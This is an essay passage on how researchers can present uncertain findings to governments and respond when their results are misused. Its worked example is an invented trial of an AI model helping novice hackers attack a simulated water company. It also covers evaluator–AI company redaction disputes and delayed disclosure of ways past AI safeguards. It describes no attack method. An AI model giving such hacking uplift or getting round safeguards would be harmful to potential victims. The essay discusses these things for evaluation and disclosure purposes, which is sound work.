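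Some readers of the BBC website saw unemployment described as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", while others saw only "3.9%". Those shown the range regarded the figure as less certain, but their trust in it and in the statisticians was not measurably different. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for Covid-19 figures in a survey of 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in its source.

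A slight loss of trust in the number is not necessarily bad, because people should rely less on an uncertain figure than on a certain one. However, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 8% and 20% of participants took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, while between 25% and 49% took it as a sign of honesty or competence.

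In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, the word "estimated" on its own did not make a figure seem less certain. Halving or doubling the width of a range did not reliably change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers notice a range but may not think about its size, so a study with a wide interval should explain what it means, for example by adding "which includes no effect at all".

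### Decide in advance what each result would mean

Researchers who register their main analysis before they collect data, as Hong and colleagues did, can't pick whichever analysis looks best afterwards. But a minister can still claim that the result, whatever it is, supports the policy she already wanted. Researchers can make that harder by publishing, before the trial, what each possible result would mean for a decision.

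Suppose researchers plan to test whether an AI model helps novices break into a simulated water company's computers. One option for the government is to restrict the model's help with hacking to verified security workers, which would cost other users £10 million a year. The researchers assume that each percentage point added to novices' success rate would cause £2 million of damage a year. The restriction would then pay for itself if AI raised the success rate by more than 5 points. Before the trial, they write down what they would conclude:

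- If the whole interval lies above 5 points, the result favours the restriction.
- If the whole interval lies below 5 points, the result counts against it.
- If the interval includes 5 points, the best estimate is a reason for a temporary decision either way, and someone should repeat the trial.

Writing this down can expose a weak design. Suppose researchers plan for 100 people in each group and expect about 20% to succeed without AI. The interval would extend about 11 points on either side of the estimate. Even if AI made no difference, the whole interval would fall below 5 points only about one time in seven, so the trial would be unlikely to reassure anyone. With 500 people in each group, the interval would extend just under 5 points on either side, and the chance of a reassuring result would rise to about half. Researchers who do this calculation before the trial can avoid the complaint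 1a3orn made about the bioterrorism studies.

Researchers can also collect predictions of a study's result. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result of their trial. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the programmers' time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected a 38% cut. Those forecasts make it hard to claim that everyone had expected a slowdown.

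None of the experiments described here tested whether advance statements change how politicians use a study. Advance statements also have drawbacks. The researchers have to choose a threshold, and officials may reject it. A new model or a cheaper safeguard could make the plan outdated before the results arrive. A government may also ignore the plan, though journalists could then point out that the government had known what the result was supposed to mean.

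### Show which values lead to which policy

Researchers can describe several policies, which makes it easier to contradict a minister who says that experts "support" hers. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the climate panel's working group on cutting emissions, and Martin Kowarsch, a philosopher, recommend this in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). They compare scientific advisers to mapmakers who show politicians several routes and where each leads. They say advisers should describe each policy's aims, costs and side effects together, because people may change their aims when they learn what achieving them would involve.

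For the water company, a short map might look like this:

| Policy | Who bears the cost | Who would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | Victims of any extra break-ins | People who value open access more than a modest reduction in risk |
| Give hacking help only to verified security workers | Students and amateurs, who lose a useful tool | People who think that preventing attacks matters more than equal access |
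| Make water companies repair known flaws | Water customers, through their bills | People who think companies should secure their systems against every attacker |

The trial mainly bears on the choice between the first two options and provides little evidence about the third, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI. Without the map, people debating the trial might never consider that option. Parkhurst would call this "issue bias", and a map is one of the few measures that can reduce it.

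A map of policy options takes up space in a study, and the researchers still decide which options to include. They can make the one they favour look better by presenting the others so that readers will reject them, as David Sencer did in his swine flu memo. Asking people who disagree about the policy to suggest options before publication would help.

In *Backtracking and the ethics of framing* (2013), Daniel McKaughan and Kevin Elliott make the complementary proposal that scientists give readers enough information to "backtrack", meaning to see how a value influenced a description and consider what follows without it. They propose this because scientists can't describe research without framing it, and a frame may depend on values. Their example is research on voles, in which talk of a "monogamy gene" makes a result about animal behaviour sound like an explanation of human marriage.

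In the water company study, the value judgement is in the 5-point threshold. The researchers got it by dividing £10 million by £2 million of damage per point, so a reader who disagrees can put in another number. Someone who thinks each point would cause £5 million of damage would favour the restriction above 2 points, while someone who thinks it would cause £1 million would favour it only above 10. If the researchers had written only that a rise above 5 points is "dangerous", neither reader could have worked out their own threshold.

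The drawback is that opponents can also see which assumption to attack. The £2 million is a guess, and a company that dislikes the restriction will say so. That is still better than arguing about whether the model is "dangerous" when nobody can find out why they disagree.

### Who took part in the tests

The experiments on caveats and numbers tested readers, press offices and journalism students. None of them was a test on policymakers.

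| Measure | Change it guards against | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of unsupported conclusions | A stretched result or lost condition | Nobody; METR's trial is a single case | People misreported the trial anyway, but others could easily correct them |
| Limit in the headline claim | A stretched result or lost condition | Press offices, news readers and journalism students | Hedges often reached the news, with no clear loss of coverage |
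| Numbers beside words | A missing interval or a vague term | The public | Little loss of trust |
| Meaning of each result stated in advance | A claim that any result supports the policy | Nobody | Argument only |
| Map of several policies | A claim that the experts back one policy | Nobody | Argument only |
| Visible value judgements | A preference presented as a finding | Nobody | Argument only |

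Experiments on officials have tested different things and give mixed guidance. Brazilian mayors acted on research when somebody told them about it, so a clear finding can influence a government. But Danish councillors relied more on their prior attitudes when they were given more figures. This suggests that one estimate with one interval would serve a politician better than a long table, though the Danish experiment did not test that.

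Clear writing helps most when the reader wants to understand. Alex Stevens's colleagues had read his caveats before they removed them, so clearer writing could not have stopped them. It can only make such a change more obvious to people who read both versions.

### A model abstract

The abstract below uses all six measures for the water company trial. Its results are invented.

> **A 2026 AI model raised novices' success rate in breaking into one simulated water company by about 8 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 13).** We gave 1,000 computing students eight hours to break into the same simulated network. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the AI model. With AI, 140 of 500 succeeded (28%), compared with 100 of 500 without it (20%). Before the trial, we calculated that restricting the model's help with hacking would be worthwhile if the model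 raised success by more than 5 points, assuming that the restriction would cost users £10 million a year and that each point would cause £2 million of damage a year. Because the interval includes 5 points, under our plan we favour a temporary restriction and a second trial. People who value the damage or the lost access differently may reasonably disagree. We did not test whether repairing water companies' computers would work better.

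**What this does not show**

- That attacks on real water companies will increase by 8 points. The trial did not measure how many people would try, or how many the police would catch.
- How much the model helps trained hackers.
- How much later models, or the same model with different safeguards, would help novices.
- That a restriction is better than repairing the computers.

The title includes the result because many readers will read only the title. It also includes the year, the novices and the simulation, so anyone who shortens it to "AI makes hacking easier" has to remove all three. The interval comes right after the estimate, so a journalist copying the title would have to cut it deliberately. The title avoids words such as "substantially", which readers could interpret differently.

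The counts in the abstract let readers check a misleading percentage. If a press officer truthfully announces that AI "boosts hacking success by 40%", readers can see that this means 40 more successes among 500 people.

The sentence about the 5-point threshold includes the words "before the trial" so that readers know the researchers didn't choose it to fit the result. Those words are useful only if the researchers also published the plan at that time, with a date others can check. The two sums of money let readers trace the conclusion to its assumptions. At the best estimate, the restriction would prevent £16 million of damage a year at a cost of £10 million. At the ends of the interval, it would prevent either £6 million, which is less than the cost, or £26 million, so the plan calls for a second trial.

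The £2 million is the weakest number in the abstract because it is an estimate of real-world damage drawn from success in a simulation. If the researchers had no basis for it, it would be safer to leave it out, report the 8 points, and say that the government has to judge how much harm each point would do.

The sentence on repairing computers is a very short policy map. It shows a minister that there is another option, and it keeps her from credibly claiming that the researchers compared the options and chose hers. The full map belongs in the paper, where there is room to say who would pay for each policy.

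The list covers the misreadings that would change a decision most. It leaves out minor limits, such as whether the students were tired after eight hours, because a long list would make the important ones easy to miss. The first item is there because the most likely exaggeration is a headline about attacks on real water companies. The last item is needed because the abstract makes a recommendation, and a minister who wanted a permanent restriction could drop "temporary" and the request for a second trial, then quote the rest as the researchers' advice. If the researchers expect that, they could end the abstract after the results and publish the recommendation separately, though fewer people would then see the reasoning behind it.

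## What can researchers do before an announcement and after a misuse?

The careful abstract of the water company trial protects its authors only if people read it. A government press office usually writes its own summary, and researchers may first hear it on the evening news. Researchers have the most influence before they sign a contract, when the ministry still needs their agreement.

### Agree on publication before starting work

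The engineers who reviewed the 2010 drilling report never saw the final summary, so they could object only afterwards. Engineers hired to assess the imaginary dam could ask the ministry for these terms:

- They may publish the full report 60 days after delivering it, whatever it concludes.
- The ministry may correct errors and remove details that would help someone attack the dam. The engineers may disclose what kind of material it removed and whether their conclusions depend on it.
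- The ministry needs their written approval for the final wording and layout of any summary that mentions them.
- They may withdraw their names and say publicly that they have done so.

The third term includes layout because in the drilling case officials misled readers by moving an accurate sentence.

AI evaluators have been negotiating similar terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, but each could remove non-public information about itself or leave the pilot without the public finding out. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. Although it didn't need the companies' approval, METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because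 its work depends on good relations with the companies.

In October 2026 the terms became a public dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

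Editing can change how a report reads without changing its conclusions. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, also citing Reuters, writes in *Контроль замість безпеки* that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those in the upper two tiers don't, but Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, which the evaluators may publicly question. METR is in the top tier, and SecureBio, which was reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, was in the lowest.

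Three weeks later, METR used its right to disclose redactions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study it had begun under a separate arrangement. METR said at the top that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with full control of the text could have kept the agreement about low risk and cut the concern about the threshold.

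### Approve the summary line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a more elaborate procedure. Scientists write a long report and draft a summary for policymakers. Delegates from member governments then meet the scientists, usually for about a week, and agree on every line of the summary by consensus. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole rather than line by line.

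A government that has approved each sentence can't easily claim later that the scientists exaggerated. But any government can delay approval of a sentence it dislikes. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained after a 2014 meeting in Berlin that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of his section of the summary. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers. Delegates at the same meeting removed charts that grouped countries by income, which some governments feared would affect negotiations over who should cut emissions. The summary remained accurate and the full report still included the charts, but few ministers would look for them there.

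Approval also does not bind a government for long. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

The procedure suits disputes in which people might later deny what the scientists found, but it works poorly when one of the approvers wants to hide a finding. The dam engineers could reduce that problem by approving a one-page summary jointly with the ministry while keeping their right to publish the full report without the ministry's approval.

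### Two reports on AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, resembles the IPCC's work but was produced by a different procedure. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the text. They made no specific policy recommendations.

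If a minister claims that the report's authors support her bill, researchers can easily show that she is wrong, because the authors recommended no bill. However, no government has committed itself to any sentence in the report, so a minister can dismiss it more easily than a summary her own delegates approved. Bengio told Time magazine that the United States had backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one.

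The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) went further towards giving advice. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it after vetoing the safety bill SB 1047, and Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes led the work. The report recommended principles such as more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but took no position on any particular bill.

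| Document | Who controls the wording | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary for policymakers | Governments and authors, by consensus | No particular policy |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Its writers | No particular policy |
| California report | Its authors | Principles, but no particular bill |

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, cited the California report in support of his next bill, SB 53. The bill's whistleblower protections can't have come from the report, because they were already in the bill by February 2025 and the report's first draft appeared in March. In July, after the final version of the report came out, Wiener added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and said he was following the report's recommendations. Newsom also credited the report when he signed the law in September.

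Wiener had wanted similar duties in 2024, so the report probably did more to help him pass them than to give him the idea. But he left out much of the older bill, including its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down fully. The final law doesn't require independent audits either, although the report had stressed the value of outside evaluation. Wiener's use of the report was mostly fair. It would be wrong to say that the report endorsed SB 53, and this is easy to prove because the report deliberately judged no bill.

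### A briefing on Tylenol

Researchers have reason to be cautious about the common advice to brief officials in person so that misunderstandings don't reach the public. At the White House in September 2025, President Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., linked autism to taking acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, during pregnancy. Trump repeatedly told pregnant women not to take it.

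Officials relied partly on a review published that August by Diddier Prada, Andrea Baccarelli and two colleagues. It covered 46 studies of acetaminophen use in pregnancy and neurodevelopmental disorders in children, including autism and ADHD, and 27 of them had found a link. Counting studies does not show how large an effect is or whether the drug causes it. Women take acetaminophen for fever and infection, which might also affect a baby. Genes could influence both a mother's use of painkillers and her child's development.

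A Swedish study of nearly 2.5 million children, published in 2024, found that 1.53% of children whose mothers had used the drug had an autism diagnosis by age ten, compared with 1.33% of the others. The link disappeared when the researchers compared siblings, which removes many differences between families. The estimated ratio of autism rates was then 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.04. Prada and colleagues knew of this study and argued that sibling comparisons can miss real effects. They recommended the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, under medical guidance.

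Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health, had discussed the research with Kennedy and with Jay Bhattacharya, head of the National Institutes of Health. In a statement on the day of the announcement, Baccarelli said the association was strongest after four weeks or more of use and that more research was needed to establish causation. He advised caution, especially about heavy or prolonged use, but called the drug an important treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy.

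At the press conference, Marty Makary, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quoted Baccarelli as saying that there was a causal relationship. Baccarelli had argued for a causal relationship in 2023 as a paid expert witness for families suing over the drug, and the judge had excluded his testimony as unreliable. Officials could therefore use a firmer claim that Baccarelli had made himself. In a letter to doctors that day, the FDA itself wrote that nobody had established a causal relationship and that some studies contradicted the link.

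Kennedy had promised in April that the government would know by September what had caused the "autism epidemic". Scientists who meet an official with such a deadline should expect even a weak finding to become an announcement. But refusing to meet Kennedy would not have protected Baccarelli, because the review was public. Giving officials a written summary and publishing it at the same time would have been safer, with a sentence such as "This does not show that acetaminophen causes autism, and it is not a reason to leave a fever untreated." He would also have needed to explain how this statement fitted with his evidence in court.

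### METR corrects its most famous graph

METR's graph of "time horizons" shows how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon is one that METR predicts would succeed half the time at tasks that take experts two hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a note in which Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main creators, corrected several readings of it:

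- The horizon is not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people.
- It is imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so its upper end was 11 times its lower end.
- It does not apply to every kind of work. Horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.
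- It does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

Kwa also said he still thought METR had measured the long-run trend well, with horizons doubling every six or seven months. An error that changes all task times by the same factor would not affect that rate. If METR had doubled every human time by mistake, true horizons of 2 and 4 hours would appear as 4 and 8 hours, which is still one doubling. But an error only in the long tasks would distort the trend, and Kwa acknowledged that most of the longer tasks lacked measured human times.

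He doubted the corrections would last. He told MIT Technology Review's Grace Huckins, for *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (February 2026), that people hyping AI would drop METR's caveats whatever METR did.

Some journalists took up the corrections. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, listed the misunderstandings after reading METR's explanations and talking to its staff. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. But in April, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) still described optimists using the graph to claim that human-level AI was close, and people worried about AI safety using it as evidence of coming catastrophe, though METR had measured neither. In November, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important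 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from the graph gave horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI had found in its own work. Despite his title, much of his complaint is about people who apply a benchmark to real work, which Kwa had warned against.

The note evidently did not stop the misreadings, partly because screenshots of the graph leave it out. Nobody can tell how much worse the misreadings would have been without it. METR now answers the main ones on the graph's web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns beside the graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That is a better place for a caveat than a separate article, though a screenshot can still crop it out.

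Admitting a weakness also makes it easier for other researchers to fix it. In the note, Kwa recommended that somebody fit a more flexible curve to the data. Fithian (2026) did so in October, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

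In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark itself is flawed because its tasks are unrealistic and METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample of its peers. If he is right, explaining the graph better would not be enough. In November, METR addressed part of this objection by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

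### Complaints, joint letters and testimony

A researcher who finds a public claim misleading can do more than publish a note. A response may change the official's wording, the public record or the decision, and it may change one without changing the others.

In Britain anyone can complain to the statistics regulator, which takes little more than writing a letter. The regulator can criticise an official publicly but can't order a correction. In September 2017 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, repeated the claim that leaving the European Union would give Britain control of about £350 million a week. David Norgrove, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, told him that this was "a clear misuse of official statistics", because the figure ignored money that Britain either never sent or got back. Johnson accused Norgrove of distorting what he had written and did not withdraw the claim, but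 the letter still gives journalists an authority to quote whenever someone repeats it. The regulator also criticised the October 2020 Covid-19 scenarios, and the lockdown stayed in place.

Joint letters take more work, but officials find it harder to dismiss several experts than one. The drilling engineers needed only a short letter, because they knew what they had approved, and they received an apology. The climate scientists' response to the Energy Department's report took more than 85 people and ran to over 400 pages.

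Testimony can reach lawmakers before they decide. In May 1989, before the NASA climate scientist James Hansen appeared before a Senate subcommittee, White House budget officials inserted a passage into his written testimony that cast doubt on his conclusions. Hansen warned Senator Al Gore in advance, and when Gore asked about the passage at the hearing, Hansen said it did not reflect his views. Within days, after front-page coverage, the administration dropped its reluctance to begin talks on a climate treaty. Other governments were also pressing for talks, so the hearing was probably only one reason.

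| Response | Did the official change the wording? | Did it correct the record? | Did the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about £350 million | No | Yes | No |
| Drilling engineers' letter | Yes, with an apology | Yes | Not directly; a court blocked the first moratorium |
| Climate scientists' rebuttal | No, but the Environmental Protection Agency stopped relying on the report | Yes | No |
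| Hansen's testimony | The White House did not defend it for long | Yes | Possibly |

These are famous cases, and scientists who complained without any result are less likely to appear in a table like this. Even in these cases, correcting the record was much easier than changing a decision.

### What it cost David Nutt

Hansen kept his job, but David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, lost his unpaid position as chair of Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In 2008 the council advised the government to keep cannabis in class C, the category for the least harmful illegal drugs. Ministers moved it to class B in January 2009. They were entitled to overrule the council, but Nutt criticised their reasoning in a lecture, which a research centre published in October 2009. He also argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy.

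The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt on 30 October, arguing that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. A minister may well stop consulting an adviser who publicly attacks her, but Nutt was describing research in his own field, and his dismissal gave other scientists a reason to keep quiet about theirs. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

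Scientists responded by drafting principles for the treatment of independent advisers, and the government published its own version in March 2010. The principles allow advisers to publish their research and communicate their advice even when it conflicts with policy, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers who reject advice should publicly explain why, and should "accurately represent the evidence" when they do. This is close to what MPs had asked for in 2006.

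The principles might not have prevented Nutt's dismissal, because they also tell both sides not to "undermine mutual trust", and a minister could use that phrase against an adviser who embarrasses her. Cannabis is still in class B. Nutt set up an independent committee on drugs in 2010 and continued to publish, which was easier for a university professor than it would be for an evaluator whose employer depends on access to AI companies.

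### Is it ever right to withhold a result?

Researchers who withhold a result because they expect it to be misused are selecting evidence, just as a ministry does when it publishes only the most convenient of five surveys. Suppose the dam engineers suppressed the survey that put the yearly risk at 0.5%, because the ministry would use it to avoid repairs. Anyone who found out would have good reason to distrust the 3% estimate.

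A stronger reason to withhold some details is that they would help people cause the harm being studied. Researchers who find a way past an AI model's safeguards can report that they succeeded, tell the company how, and delay publishing the method until the company has had time to respond. The Government Accountability Office published the weakness it found in chatbots without revealing which chatbot had produced which attack plan.

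The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report is harder to judge. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks. The second reason could justify secrecy in the public interest, but the first mainly protects Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which applies to a particular redaction.

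In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) objects more generally to relying on private judgement. The study of how people might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods, and she argues that researchers can't develop safety standards from evidence they can't see. Her argument is strongest for results that others could use to test a method, and weaker for instructions that would let somebody copy an attack. When researchers have to withhold evidence, they could describe what kind it is, say which conclusions depend on it, set a date to reconsider withholding it, and let a second independent team examine it.

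### What to do after being misquoted

Suppose a minister cites the water company trial and announces, "Scientists have shown that AI makes attacks on our water supply 40% more likely." The researchers, who had tested only novices against a simulated network, could respond in this order:

1. **Find the original statement.** A newspaper may have shortened it, or the minister may have added a caveat in the next sentence. Save the recording or transcript, and write down exactly where it departs from the study.
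2. **Check any confidentiality terms.** A researcher who works for a company or advises a government should know what the contract allows before replying. A co-author with fewer restrictions may be able to speak first.
3. **Ask the minister's office for a correction the same day.** Offer a replacement she could actually use, such as "In a simulation, AI raised novices' success rate from 20% to 28%." Set a short deadline, and don't accuse her of lying, since the error may have come from her staff or from the university's own press release.
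4. **Publish a short correction.** Put it on the study's own page, begin with what the trial found, and then explain that it did not measure real attacks. Send it to the journalists who reported the claim. If a vote is due within hours, do this at the same time as contacting the minister.
5. **Say what the study does support.** The trial still gives some reason for a temporary restriction. If the researchers only attack the minister's sentence, her opponents may announce that they have found AI harmless.
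6. **Bring in others if she repeats the claim.** Complain to a statistics regulator if the claim involves official figures and the country has one. A joint letter is more useful when the claim misrepresents a whole field, and each person who signs it should disclose any relevant funding.
7. **Write to the people who have yet to decide.** Send the correction to the committee considering the restriction and offer to testify. Members can then ask the minister whether she would still want the restriction if the increase were 3 points, the lower end of the trial's interval.
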